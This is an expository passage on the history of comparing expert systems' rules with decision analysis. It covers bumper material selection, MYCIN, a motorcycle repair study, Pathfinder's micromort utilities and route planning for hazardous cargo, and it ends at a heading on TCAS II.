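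An analyst can work out how risk-averse a manufacturer must be for the rule to be right. Suppose a steel bumper costs $100 to make, and a new plastic one has an even chance of costing $70 or $120, for an average of $95 (invented figures). If the two are otherwise equally good, the rule is right only for a manufacturer who would pay at least $5 a bumper to avoid the uncertainty, or $2.5 million on a run of 500,000. A large company with dozens of such projects might pay nothing, because savings on some would offset overruns on others.

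Thurston and Tian represent the utility of a cost x with a formula that allows for different attitudes:

U(x) = a − b × e^(cx)

A higher c means a stronger aversion to risk, and a and b set the scale. Suppose a cost of $50 has a utility of 1 and a cost of $150 a utility of 0. With c at 0.01, steel has a utility of 0.62 and plastic an expected utility of 0.64, so the designer should choose plastic. With c at 0.03, the utilities are 0.82 and 0.79, so the designer should choose steel. A designer with this second value of c finds the uncertain cost of plastic as bad as a certain cost of about $104.

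A second formula combines cost with other attributes, such as weight and appearance. For two attributes it is

U = [(1 + K k₁U₁)(1 + K k₂U₂) − 1] / K

k₁ is the utility of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, k₂ is the utility of the reverse, and K is calculated from them. If k₁ is 0.6 for cost and k₂ is 0.3 for appearance, K is about 0.56. A cheap, ugly bumper has a utility of 0.6, an expensive, handsome one 0.3, and a cheap, handsome one 1. The model has separate numbers for how much appearance matters and for how much the designer dislikes an uncertain cost.

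To test the approach, Thurston and Tian built two versions of a program that selects materials for car bumpers. The conventional version contained only an expert's rules. For the other, they divided the rules into objective and subjective ones. An objective rule might reject a material because the factory could not start production in time. Most of the subjective rules were for choosing among materials that would all work. Thurston and Tian kept the objective rules and replaced the subjective ones with the user's utility function, which a separate module derived from the user's choices between gambles. Users could also enter the lowest, highest and most likely values for an uncertain cost.

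For a truck, the conventional program chose a stamped steel beam with no plastic covering or energy absorber. The new version made the same choice when Thurston and Tian gave it the utilities of a typical truck designer. For an atypical designer who was much less risk-averse, it kept the steel beam but added a plastic covering and a foam absorber. By that designer's utility function, the new design scored 0.80 and the conventional one 0.64.

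The match for the typical designer is more informative than the gain from 0.64 to 0.80. The match suggests that the expert's rules contained something like the preferences Thurston and Tian attributed to that designer. The gain was almost guaranteed, because the program used the same utility function to choose the design and to score it. It is unclear how much of the change comes from risk. The conventional program assumed a truck designer who disliked risk and would pay very little for better performance or lower weight. The atypical designer's bumper has the best-looking covering and better protection than the law required, and a designer might want these even if every cost were certain.

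### Why action rules are not modular

Davis and others recommended rules partly because rules seemed modular, so that an engineer could add or remove one without changing the rest. Henrion and colleagues trace this property to logic. If every square has four sides, nothing else one learns about a square will change that. They argue that uncertain beliefs behave differently, and they call the modularity of rules about such beliefs a "myth". In their example, a person is sneezing and could have a cold or an allergy. If a cat is in the room, an allergy becomes more likely and a cold less likely. A rule that treats sneezing as evidence for a cold should therefore be weaker when a cat is present, which whoever wrote the rule would have had to anticipate.

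Their argument is about beliefs, but it applies with more force to actions, because an action rule can fail even when each finding has a fixed strength. *The Compilation of Decision Models*, a paper from the late 1980s that Microsoft put online in 2016, provides the mathematics. Its authors, Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, assume that findings are independent of one another once it is known whether the patient has the disease. Each finding then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common it is in patients with the disease as in those without. The doctor should treat if

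product of the likelihood ratios > [p*/(1 − p*)] / [p/(1 − p)]

where p is the probability of disease before any findings and p* is the action threshold.

If p is 10% and p* is 20%, the product of the likelihood ratios must be above 2.25 to justify treatment. Suppose fever has a likelihood ratio of 4 (all figures here are invented). The rule "if fever, treat" is then right when fever is the only finding. If a blood test comes back negative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.3, the product falls to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the doctor should not treat. The patient still has a fever, so the rule still matches, but its advice is now wrong because the product is below the threshold, even though fever is as strong evidence as before.

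New information can also change the threshold itself. If the patient turns out to be allergic to the drug, the probability of disease stays the same, but treatment would do more harm, so p* goes up.

Adding a condition to the rule, such as "and the blood test is not negative", would repair it, but every further finding may then need another exception. A program could instead store the right action for every combination of findings, but Heckerman and colleagues point out that this table grows exponentially. If the program stores only some of the combinations, several may match the same patient. Suppose one stored rule is to withhold treatment from patients with a fever and a negative test, and another is to treat patients with a fever and a skin rash. Both match a patient with all three findings. If a rash has a likelihood ratio of 3, the product is 3.6 and the patient should be treated. If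 the ratio is 1.5, the product is 1.8 and the patient should not be treated, although the rule for fever and rash would still be right for patients without a test result. Both rules have two conditions, so preferring the more specific rule does not help.

Heckerman and colleagues compare a program that calculates from all the evidence with one that looks up stored actions based on part of it, and they do not conclude that programs should always calculate. They consider the quality of the advice, the cost of memory and the harm from delay, which may be much greater for a patient who has the disease, as with a heart attack. They also describe trees that check findings one after another and stop when more evidence isn't worth the extra storage. Each patient follows only one path through such a tree, so its rules cannot conflict.

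The fever example shows how this comparison can favour a simple rule. Suppose 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others have a fever, and 76% of those with the disease and 20% of the others test positive. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, 260 have a fever, including 80 with the disease and 180 without it. With the original benefit of 0.20 and harm of 0.05, treating all 260 produces a net gain of 80 × 0.20 − 180 × 0.05 = 7. Treating only those who test positive raises the gain to about 10.4, a difference of 0.013 for each feverish patient. If waiting for the test does each of them more harm than that, the doctor should follow the simple rule. An engineer can use this calculation to see how much benefit is lost by following the simple rule, and when a faster test would justify replacing it.

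### Replies from the defenders of rules

Stating all these numbers takes work, and many of them are hard to obtain, a difficulty that lasted well beyond this period. In 2000 Lucas, Schurink and Hoepelman built models for infectious diseases mainly from expert knowledge, because their patient records were incomplete and lacked details about timing. They could still use the records to check the experts' probabilities, but there are no such records for checking utilities, and a sick person may not be able to answer a long series of questions about gambles. A designer choosing a bumper for half a million trucks can spend an hour on such questions, but for a feverish patient at a night clinic, a rule with an openly stated threshold may be the most that anyone can manage.

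Another reply is that the exact numbers often make no difference. *Steps Towards Programs that Manage Uncertainty*, a paper from the 1980s that appeared online in 2013, observes that the choice of action often doesn't depend on the precise degree of belief in a hypothesis, and deliberately compares this to the way MYCIN covered all likely organisms. If one safe drug works against both organisms that a patient may have, it hardly matters whether their probabilities are 60% and 40% or the reverse. The computer scientist Paul Cohen likewise held that good strategies should not depend on how a program combines its evidence. Even the results of a decision analysis may not depend much on exact numbers. In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, a reissue of a 1990 paper on engine faults, Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) found their results quite robust to inaccurate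 probabilities and costs.

This reply is strong where it applies, but it mostly concerns probabilities. The drug that covers both organisms is best only if its side effects are acceptable, and *Steps Towards Programs that Manage Uncertainty* itself says that a program must weigh an action's costs against what it achieves. Testing whether advice is insensitive also requires numbers. Kalagnanam and Henrion could vary their costs because they had written them down. An engineer with only a set of rules can change a rule and see what happens, as Clancey and Cooper did with MYCIN's certainty factors, but cannot vary a utility that the program does not contain.

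Other researchers wanted programs to reason about the considerations instead of reducing them to numbers. Jon Doyle argued in the 1980s for recording the reasons behind an assumption, and John Fox and Simon Parsons later developed methods for building arguments for and against an action. In Cohen's theory of endorsements, a degree of belief is a collection of reasons to believe and disbelieve. For the seven-year-old, such a program might list "more likely to cure the infection" in favour of tetracycline and "may stain the teeth" against it. Parents can follow this list and add a consideration the program missed.

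Decision theorists had trouble matching this. In *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988) acknowledged that computers tend to explain such advice mathematically. Because human analysts can give intuitive explanations based on decision trees, the three researchers wrote a program to help computers do the same. But Henrion and colleagues found virtually no evidence that certainty factors or fuzzy sets (which allow a statement to be partly true) describe human reasoning better than probability does, and they said the aim was to improve on human reasoning in any case.

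*Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*, a paper from 1990 that appeared online in 2013, objects that a purely qualitative method can list reasons without settling how to weigh them. Such a method can represent that the drug theophylline might relieve asthma, but not how likely relief is or how much the patient wants it. The usual symbolic remedy is to rank the reasons, for instance by letting any reduction in the risk of death outrank any effect on appearance. This ranking gives sensible advice about a child with meningitis. But it also favours giving a child tetracycline when the drug would lower the risk of death from two in a million to one in a million and have a 60% chance of staining the teeth. Across a million such children, tetracycline would prevent one death and stain the teeth of 600,000.

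## Tests of rules against explicit probabilities and costs, 1980 to 1992

In the 1980s, many artificial intelligence researchers believed that a program would reach much the same conclusions whatever method it used to handle uncertainty. Wise and Henrion reported in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013, reissued from the 1980s) that they could find no experiments testing this belief, and they and others then ran some.

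The most direct comparison of rules with explicit probabilities and costs involved motorcycle mechanics. Kalagnanam and Henrion explain that repair is easier to study than medicine because a mechanic usually keeps going until he finds the faulty part, so an analyst can often neglect the risk of a final misdiagnosis. Every order of testing then ends in the same repair, so only the cost of the tests matters, and it can reasonably be measured in minutes.

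### Which part to test first

In an invented example, an engine has three parts, exactly one of which is faulty. Each test shows for certain whether a part works, and the cost of a test doesn't depend on when the mechanic does it. Even when only one part remains, he tests it to confirm the fault.

| Part | Probability that it is the faulty one | Cost of testing it | Cost divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
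| A | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

A mechanic who starts with the part most likely to be faulty always pays 10 to test A. He pays 3 to test B in the 50% of cases where A works, and 1 to test C in the 20% where B works too, for an average of 10 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 11.7. In the reverse order, he always pays 1 to test C, then 3 to test B in the 80% of cases where C works, and 10 to test A in the 50% where B works too, for an average of 1 + 2.4 + 5 = 8.4.

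To find the best order in general, take any two parts j and k that the mechanic tests one after the other, with costs c and probabilities p. Let R be the probability that he gets as far as this pair. Swapping the two does not affect the cost of the tests before or after them, so only these amounts matter:

- j and then k: R × cⱼ + (R − pⱼ) × cₖ
- k and then j: R × cₖ + (R − pₖ) × cⱼ

The first amount minus the second is cⱼpₖ − cₖpⱼ, so testing j first is cheaper when cⱼ/pⱼ is less than cₖ/pₖ. If a part with a higher ratio comes just before one with a lower ratio, swapping them improves the order, so the best order runs from the lowest ratio to the highest.

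In the example, this happens to be the same as testing the cheapest part first. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, A would have the lowest ratio, and the mechanic should start with it despite its cost.

An analyst can also use the rule to infer the relative test costs implied by a mechanic's habits. With the probabilities in the table, always testing A before C saves money only if testing A costs at most 2.5 times as much as testing C.

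### The motorcycle study

Kalagnanam and Henrion chose motorcycle engines partly because they already had a knowledge base for them. They picked five common symptoms, each with four to six possible faults, and wanted a rule for each symptom that gave the order in which to test the parts. They got the rules from long consultations with experienced mechanics and from a Harley-Davidson manual, and asked the mechanics to keep in mind that the aim was to find the fault as quickly as possible. One of the three mechanics refused to give any rules. He claimed that the symptoms were straightforward and that looking and listening would locate the fault, but he could say only that these tests came from long experience.

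The other two mechanics also estimated how likely each fault was, given the symptom, and how many minutes it took to check each part. The study could therefore compare each mechanic's rule with the best order according to his own numbers. These are Mechanic 2's figures for an engine that idles poorly because of the carburettor.

| Possible cause | Minutes to check | Probability | Mechanic's order | Calculated order |
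|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed needs adjusting | 15 | 0.263 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged jet | 30 | 0.105 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 3 | 1 |
| Too much fuel from the accelerating pump | 30 | 0.105 | 4 | 4 |

The mechanic's order takes 50 minutes on average, and the calculated order takes 32. He checks the jet before looking for an air leak, although checking the jet takes twice as long and the jet is a fifth as likely to be the cause. If his sole aim were to save time, checking the jet first would make sense only if he could do it in three minutes.

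The next table shows, in minutes, the average time each mechanic's rule takes for all five symptoms and how much of that time the calculated order saves.

| Symptom | Mechanic 1: time with rule | Mechanic 1: time saved | Mechanic 2: time with rule | Mechanic 2: time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idles poorly | 8 | 0 | 50 | 18 |
| Starts but runs irregularly | 24 | 7 | 43 | 7 |
| Charging system fails | 13.5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
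| Turns over, no spark | 17.5 | 0.9 | 55 | 2 |
| Turns over, has spark, won't start | 18.5 | 9.5 | 26.5 | 1.3 |

The average reduction was 16.5% for Mechanic 1 and 12% for Mechanic 2, or about 14% overall. These averages give each symptom equal weight, so a garage's saving would depend on how common each symptom was among its customers' motorcycles. For the charging system, both mechanics' rules were as fast as the calculated order.

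The probabilities and times were rough guesses, and more accurate numbers might have shown that a mechanic's rule was the best one. Kalagnanam and Henrion therefore replaced each estimate with a range of possible values and calculated how the time saved would vary. With an "error factor" of 2, for example, a check that the mechanic put at 15 minutes has a 70% chance of taking between 7.5 and 30 minutes. For the poorly idling engine, the middle 70% of the results all favoured the calculated order until the error factor reached about 2.5. They report that the calculated orders kept their advantage up to this level across the symptoms and both mechanics.

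This analysis covers errors in one mechanic's estimates, but it doesn't show that his test order would suit another workshop. The mechanics' times differed by up to a factor of three, though they agreed on which checks took longest. They disagreed about which faults were most common, and Kalagnanam and Henrion suggest this is because mechanics at dealerships mostly see new motorcycles, while those in garages see older ones. A garage that has the separate numbers can replace the probabilities and recalculate the order, which it can't do with the rule alone.

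When the researchers showed the mechanics the calculated test orders, both agreed that they were feasible. Mechanic 2 was a little surprised but, after an explanation, accepted that the new order was faster. Mechanic 1 stood to save more time on average than Mechanic 2, but he rejected the new order because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion also raise the possibility that mechanics had developed their test orders to earn money, by making a diagnosis last as long as a customer would tolerate. If so, a program built from their rules would have benefited the garage at the customer's expense, even though the interviewers had asked for the fastest order.

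The study did not time any repairs, so the 14% saving is based on the mechanics' own estimates. It is good evidence that experts' rules can conflict with the numbers the same experts supply, but weaker evidence that the experts were mistaken, because they may have had different aims.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

A medical comparison seemed to favour rules. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (Fox and Krause, 2013), which grew out of a 1991 lecture, describes two programs that diagnosed about 400 patients, each with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program used a simple form of Bayes's theorem to calculate probabilities from the symptoms. The other used rules without numbers, such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer", and chose the diagnosis with the highest ratio of supporting to opposing arguments. Both were right about 70%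 of the time, but the rule-based program requested only half of the available symptom data.

Fox and Krause note that 70% is not unusually low for this field, where a patient's history often leaves a lot of uncertainty. They take the result as evidence that the accuracy of decisions can depend very little on exact numbers. That is a reasonable conclusion about accuracy, but measuring accuracy means counting every error as equally bad.

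In an invented example, two programs each diagnose 100 patients, 10 of whom have cancer, and each gets 70 right. Missing a cancer counts as a loss of 100, and any other error as a loss of 2. The first program misses one cancer and makes 29 other errors, for a total loss of 158. The second misses eight cancers and makes 22 other errors, for a total loss of 844. The two programs are equally accurate, but a patient should much prefer the first.

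The two programs in the gastrointestinal comparison may have made similar kinds of errors, but we can't tell from an overall accuracy of 70%. Another comparison that Fox and Krause cite is more worrying, because a purely symbolic program differed from a probabilistic one only when the correct diagnosis was uncommon, with a probability of 3% or less before any symptoms were known. Chard, who made the comparison, concluded that a symbolic program would be at no disadvantage as long as it could detect these conditions. But if 3% of patients had a rare cancer and a program missed all of them, its accuracy would fall by only three percentage points.

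Accuracy also leaves out the cost of getting information, which here favours the rules. If the other half of the symptom data required an uncomfortable examination, the rule-based program would have spared patients that discomfort without losing accuracy. Its expected utility could therefore have been higher or lower than that of the probabilistic program.

### Measuring the distance from probability

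Wise and Henrion measured how far each method's conclusions were from the correct probabilities. They would have preferred to calculate the expected loss from using an inferior method, but that requires a utility function, which is often hard to obtain.

Their example was a set of nine rules for diagnosing accidents in a nuclear reactor, which linked ten findings to four types of accident through four intermediate conclusions. They gave the rules strengths of 70% to 95% and added two more rules, which set the probability of no accident at 1% and of a single accident at 95%. Rules like these don't specify every probability, so the researchers filled the gaps with the maximum entropy method, which assumes as little as possible beyond the stated numbers. They used the result as the standard of comparison. In each of four tests, they set the findings that pointed to one type of accident at 95%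 and the others at 5%.

In the test for which Wise and Henrion print figures, the average error in the intermediate conclusions was 0.36 for fuzzy sets, 0.26 for belief functions, 0.24 for certainty factors and 0.08 for a simple calculation that assumed independence. The simple calculation did much worse on the accident types themselves, with an average error of 0.34. Fuzzy sets and, to a lesser extent, certainty factors made the probabilities too extreme. Belief functions did slightly worse than random guessing. Wise and Henrion attribute this partly to the theory, which can lead the method to ignore a generally reliable source completely if there is even a remote chance that the source is wrong. They call their experiments mainly illustrative and leave a fairer test of belief functions to later work.

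The size of these errors does not determine the loss they cause. Suppose an operator should shut down a reactor if the probability of an accident is above 10%. If a program reports 90% when the correct probability is 50%, its error is 0.40, but the operator shuts the reactor down either way. If it reports 5% when the correct probability is 25%, its error is 0.20, but the operator leaves the reactor running when it should be off. Squaring the errors, as Wise and Henrion also did, gives the harmless error four times the weight of the dangerous one.

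In *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a follow-up study from the 1980s that focused on MYCIN's method, Wise (2013) first re-examined data that MYCIN's designers had published. Certainty factors had moved in response to evidence by only about 51% of the correct amount. If evidence should raise the probability of an infection from 10% to 40%, a program with this bias would raise it to about 25%, and a doctor who treats at 30% or above would wrongly withhold treatment.

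Wise traces much of this under-response to the way MYCIN handled rules with several conditions, which was to use only the certainty factor of the weakest one. He then ran small sets of up to twelve rules through many combinations of evidence and scored each method on a scale where 1 was a perfect match with probability, 0 was random guessing, and −1 was the worst possible result. MYCIN's average scores ranged from 0.52 to nearly 1, depending on the structure of the rules. The lowest average for a method that assumed findings were independent was 0.64.

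One of Wise's experiments showed that correcting a single defect in a rule-based program can make its results worse. If a finding makes a disease more likely, its absence should make the disease less likely, but MYCIN left the conclusion unchanged when a rule's condition was false. Wise built a version that corrected this, and its worst average score was 0.01, hardly better than guessing. The original method's failure to react had often cancelled out the overreaction caused by ignoring some of the evidence.

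### Pathfinder's price for each misdiagnosis

Pathfinder was a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes from tissue viewed under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1983. They included David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, who supplied the expert knowledge. The program covered more than 60 diseases, including fatal cancers and infections that need no treatment.

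The first version of Pathfinder used logical rules. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, explain that they abandoned it because it did not account for uncertainty and because it worked through its rules in a fixed order, so it asked many questions that did not help distinguish between the diseases still under consideration.

The next version used a method inspired by belief functions. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman 2013, first presented in 1988) reports that while Nathwani was testing it, his colleagues switched the program to Bayes's theorem without telling him, and he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" In a later formal comparison, where all three methods used the same probabilities from Nathwani, Bayes's theorem agreed with his judgment better than either the earlier method or one closely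 related to certainty factors. Heckerman warns against extending this result to other fields.

For every pair of diseases, Pathfinder also had a utility for having one and being diagnosed with the other. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) argues that these utilities should be the patient's, because a pathologist only provides information. In practice the utilities were Nathwani's, because he knew what each mistake would lead to. He was aware that specialists like to distinguish between diseases with the same treatment because it helps research, and that they find errors embarrassing and worry about lawsuits. To set these interests aside, he imagined that he had each disease himself.

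The outcomes ranged from a needless course of antibiotics to death from an untreated cancer, so the researchers needed a scale that could cover both. They used the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, and proceeded as follows:

1. They asked Nathwani how much he would pay to avoid various small risks of death. His answers were roughly proportional to the risk, at about $20 per micromort.
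2. For minor outcomes, they asked how much he would pay to avoid them. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, for example, that outcome was as bad as 5 micromorts.
3. For serious outcomes, they asked him to imagine a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly. The risk of death at which he had no preference between taking the pill and living with the outcome was its value.

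The pill was necessary because measuring large risks in money leads to absurd results. Someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not agree to certain death for $10 million, the proportional amount.

With 60 diseases, there are 3,600 pairs. Nathwani grouped diseases with the same treatment and outlook into 36 classes, which left 1,296 pairs. The researchers avoided more than 80% of these assessments by breaking outcomes into parts, such as the harm from a delay in treatment. Assessing the utilities still took about 60 hours, compared with 39 hours for the probabilities in the later version of Pathfinder.

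The right diagnosis can depend on the patient's utilities. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and otherwise has mononucleosis, an infection that can look similar. Heckerman puts the chance of curing Hodgkin's disease at 90% with a prompt diagnosis and under 20% after a missed one, so missing it lowers the chance of survival by at least 70 percentage points. Treating a patient who doesn't have the cancer exposes them to radiation and chemotherapy, and probably makes them sterile. A patient who considers this as bad as a 5% chance of death has an action threshold of 0.05/(0.70 + 0.05), or about 7%, and should start treatment. Someone who considers it as bad as a 10% chance of death has a threshold of 12.5% and should wait for more evidence.

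For this reason, Heckerman and colleagues had Pathfinder list the diseases with their probabilities and suggest which features of the tissue to examine next, but did not allow it to recommend a diagnosis. It chose which features to suggest using Nathwani's utilities, in a calculation like Gorry's that weighed the value of an observation against its cost. In an informal study, the suggestions were often similar with much cruder utilities that penalized only confusing a benign disease with a malignant one. The team concluded that one person's utilities were good enough for choosing observations but not for making a diagnosis.

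### What the errors cost

Heckerman and Nathwani used the utilities to compare two versions of Pathfinder on 53 difficult cases. Pathfinder 1 assumed that tissue features were independent once the disease was known, while Pathfinder 2 used a belief network to represent dependencies among them. A community pathologist examined the tissue and entered what she saw. Nathwani then gave his own probabilities for the diseases based on the same observations, and these served as the standard.

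For each case, the researchers found the diagnosis with the highest expected utility under the program's probabilities and the one with the highest under Nathwani's. If the two diagnoses differed, the researchers used Nathwani's probabilities to calculate how much expected utility the patient would lose from the program's diagnosis.

| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating of the probabilities (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
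| Diagnoses that matched the standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

Pathfinder 1 and Pathfinder 2 matched the standard at similar rates, 89% and 94% of cases, but the average loss across all cases was 21 times as large with Pathfinder 1. Its six disagreements with the standard had an average loss of about 3,000 micromorts each, compared with about 280 for Pathfinder 2's three.

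This difference is less certain than its size suggests. By the researchers' test, a difference at least as large would arise by chance 8% of the time. The uncertainty comes from the spread of the losses, which implies that a single case accounts for nearly half of Pathfinder 1's total. Because serious errors are rare, weighting errors by their consequences requires many more cases than counting them.

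The difference in Nathwani's ratings was much less likely to be due to chance (0.7%), even though he did not know which version had produced which probabilities. Heckerman and Nathwani suggest that experts are hypersensitive to diagnostic errors, whether or not they matter to the patient, because the experts' integrity is at stake. If so, expert ratings also contain an implied value judgment. This would matter for other studies that relied on such ratings, such as the MYCIN evaluation.

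Nathwani had supplied Pathfinder's probabilities and utilities as well as the standard for judging it, so the test measured how closely the program reproduced his reasoning. It could not have shown that the program was better than he was. The researchers had considered using the patient's true disease as the standard, but in a separate study, non-specialists' mistakes in recognizing features had completely hidden the difference between the two versions.

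The researchers also calculated whether Pathfinder 2 had been worth the extra work. It took about 40 more hours to build than Pathfinder 1, which they valued at $400 an hour, or $16,000 in all. At Nathwani's $20 per micromort, the better diagnoses were worth about $6,000 per case, so the work paid for itself after three cases. They stress that the losses apply to other patients only to the extent that their utilities match those in the model. For patients who would pay only $2 to avoid a micromort but otherwise shared Nathwani's utilities, the improvement would be worth about $650 per case, and the work would pay for itself after 25 cases.

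## Route planning and collision avoidance with uncertain outcomes, 1983 to 2026

A program that plans routes needs, as Pathfinder did, a single scale for very different outcomes, so that it can compare a slow, safe road with a quick, dangerous one. Aircraft collision avoidance systems have to balance needless warnings against missed ones. For decades these systems relied on written rules, but engineers have since designed a replacement that calculates its advice from stated probabilities and costs.

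### Time, fuel and danger in one number

A route planner represents a map as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road, which programmers call edges. It gives each edge a cost and searches for the route with the lowest total. If drivers care about several things, the cost has to combine them, for example:

edge cost = a × minutes + b × kilometres + c × litres of fuel + d × micromorts

The weights a, b, c and d are exchange rates. Suppose a driver can cross a mountain range by either of two routes. Danger is measured in micromorts, the unit Pathfinder used for a one-in-a-million chance of death. All figures in this example are invented.

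| | Minutes | Kilometres | Litres of fuel | Micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 50 | 80 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Mountain road | 44 | 50 | 5 | 1.0 |

With weights of $0.50 a minute, $0.10 a kilometre for wear on the car, $2 a litre for fuel and $5 a micromort, the motorway costs $46 and the mountain road $42, so the planner picks the mountain road. At $20 a micromort, Nathwani's figure for small risks to himself, the totals are $49 and $57, and it picks the motorway. The choice changes at $10 a micromort, the price of 20 minutes' driving. A designer who enters each weight in dollars may never have thought about the rate at which they trade time for risk, although the program applies it to every journey. If the $0.10 a kilometre already includes fuel, the planner also counts fuel twice and favours short roads too much.

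A planner made of rules can set exchange rates without containing any weights. Suppose it has these two rules:

1. If a city has a bypass, take the bypass.
2. If a road is icy, avoid it unless the detour takes more than 30 minutes.

Rule 1 has no limit on the extra time, so it puts even the smallest benefit to the city's residents above any delay to the driver. Rule 2 has a limit, but the limit doesn't depend on the length of the icy stretch. If ice adds 0.1 micromorts per kilometre, a 2-kilometre stretch adds 0.2 micromorts and a 20-kilometre stretch adds 2. A planner following Rule 2 would take a half-hour detour to avoid either one, which amounts to 150 minutes per micromort for the short stretch and 15 for the long one.

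### When travel times are uncertain

Suppose one road always takes 30 minutes, while another, which has a drawbridge, takes 20 minutes with a probability of 0.9 and 80 minutes with a probability of 0.1. The second road takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 minutes on average, so a planner that stores only average times will choose it for every traveller. This suits a courier who makes the trip every day and would save about 400 minutes over 100 trips. But a traveller whose train leaves in 40 minutes will catch it by the first road and has a 10% chance of missing it by the second. If missing the train is as bad as losing m minutes, the second road is equivalent to an average of 26 + 0.1m minutes, so this traveller should take the first road whenever m is above 40.

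Even when the full range of travel times is stored, the usual search methods may fail, because they save work by keeping only the best route to each junction. Suppose both roads lead to the same roundabout. If the station is at the roundabout, the sure road is better. If the station is 15 minutes farther on, the sure road takes 45 minutes in total and always misses the train, while the uncertain road takes 35 minutes and catches it nine times out of ten. A search that compared the two roads by their chance of reaching the roundabout within 40 minutes would already have discarded the uncertain one.

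In *Optimal paths in graphs with stochastic or multidimensional weights* (1983), the computer scientist Ronald Loui used a utility function to define which of two routes is better, and stated conditions under which standard search methods still find the best route. The same formulation covers uncertain travel times and routes with several kinds of cost. A search that keeps only one route to each junction is sure to find the best route only if the better of two routes to a junction stays better whatever road comes next. This condition holds if utility falls in proportion to travel time, because the average time of a journey is the sum of the averages of its parts, but it does not hold if utility depends on meeting a deadline.

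With a general utility function, a search can safely discard a route only if another is at least as likely to have arrived by every possible time. Neither road to the roundabout can be discarded, because the uncertain road gives a better chance of arriving within 25 minutes and the sure road gives a better chance of arriving within 40. A journey with 20 such choices in a row has more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and the search may have to keep most of them. Loui's approach also allows approximations, which may be the only practical option on a large map.

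There is one convenient way to make a planner cautious. If the harm from a journey grows exponentially with its length, as in the formula that Thurston and Tian used for the cost of bumpers, and delays on different roads are independent, the planner can give each road the cost

(1/c) × ln(average of e^(c × minutes))

and add these costs as usual. With c at 0.01, the uncertain road counts as 27.9 minutes, and the planner still prefers it to the sure 30. With c at 0.02, it counts as 30.4 minutes, and the planner takes the sure road. A designer might well choose this formula because it makes the search easy. The program would then have an attitude to risk that came from the mathematics and not from its users, and it would not fit a traveller with a train to catch.

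### Different definitions of danger

Planning routes for trucks that carry hazardous materials such as chlorine or petrol raises a further difficulty, because there are several ways to measure the danger. A handbook chapter by Erkut, Tjandra and Verter cites a US government estimate of 800,000 domestic hazardous shipments a day in 1998. Here are three invented routes for one such shipment.

| | Accidents per million trips | People harmed per accident | People harmed per million trips | People living along the route |
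|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway through a city | 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Country road | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Mountain road | 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Suppose a truck carrying hazardous cargo can take a route through a city, a country road or a mountain road. A planner that minimizes the chance of an accident sends the truck through the city. One that minimizes the average number of people harmed uses the country road, and one that minimizes the number of people living near the truck's path uses the mountain road. Each measure implies a value judgment, even though it sounds like a neutral description of danger. The first treats a spill in an empty valley as no better than one in a city. The second treats one accident that harms 300 people as equal to ten that harm 30 each. Someone who thinks the single large accident is worse could square the number of people harmed in each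 accident before averaging, and the planner would then choose the mountain road.

*Modeling of transport risk for hazardous materials* (Erkut and Verter, 1998) reviewed the prevailing models of transport risk and applied them to the US road network to test whether such differences matter in practice. Different models usually select different "optimal" routes between the same two places, and the best route under one model can do very poorly under another. A company could therefore correctly say that it had minimized risk, and residents who defined risk differently could correctly disagree.

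Even a single definition of risk can require a further choice. Value at risk, a measure from finance, is the smallest loss that a trip has no more than a chosen probability of exceeding. If that probability is 20 in a million, the planner picks the city route, which has a value at risk of zero because its chance of any accident is 10 in a million. If the probability is 5 in a million, the values at risk are 300 people for the city, 50 for the country road and 30 for the mountain road, so the planner picks the mountain road. Whoever sets the probability therefore decides whether the planner takes a rare disaster in the city into account.

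A planner can also let its users weigh the measures against each other. *Multiobjective routing of hazardous materials in stochastic networks* (1993) describes a method that finds the non-dominated routes even when the measures are uncertain, and includes an example from the area around Albany, New York. A route is non-dominated if no other route beats it on every measure. All three routes in the table would qualify, because each does best on at least one measure. An official would then have to choose among them, as the readers of Bunch and Andrew's list of medical outcomes did.

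Most planners add up the expected harm on each stretch of road, which is slightly wrong because a truck that crashes on the first stretch never reaches the second. *Transport risk models for hazardous materials* (2005) shows that models correcting this error violate two reasonable axioms. In an invented example, a truck crosses farmland, where an accident would harm one person, and then a city, where the chance of an accident is 1% and 1,000 people would be harmed. If the chance of an accident on the farmland is also 1%, the corrected expected harm is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 1,000, or about 9.9 people. If half of all trucks crash on the farm road, the figure falls to 5.5, so a planner that minimizes this figure would choose the more dangerous road because fewer trucks reach the city.

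The 2005 article avoids this by redefining the task as satisfying demand at the destination. If another truck in the example sets out after every accident until a load arrives, the expected harm per delivered load is about 10.1 people with the good farm road and 11.1 with the bad one, so the planner correctly prefers the good road. The probabilities and casualties are the same as before, but the corrected model had in effect treated a failure to deliver as harmless.

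### TCAS II and its written rules

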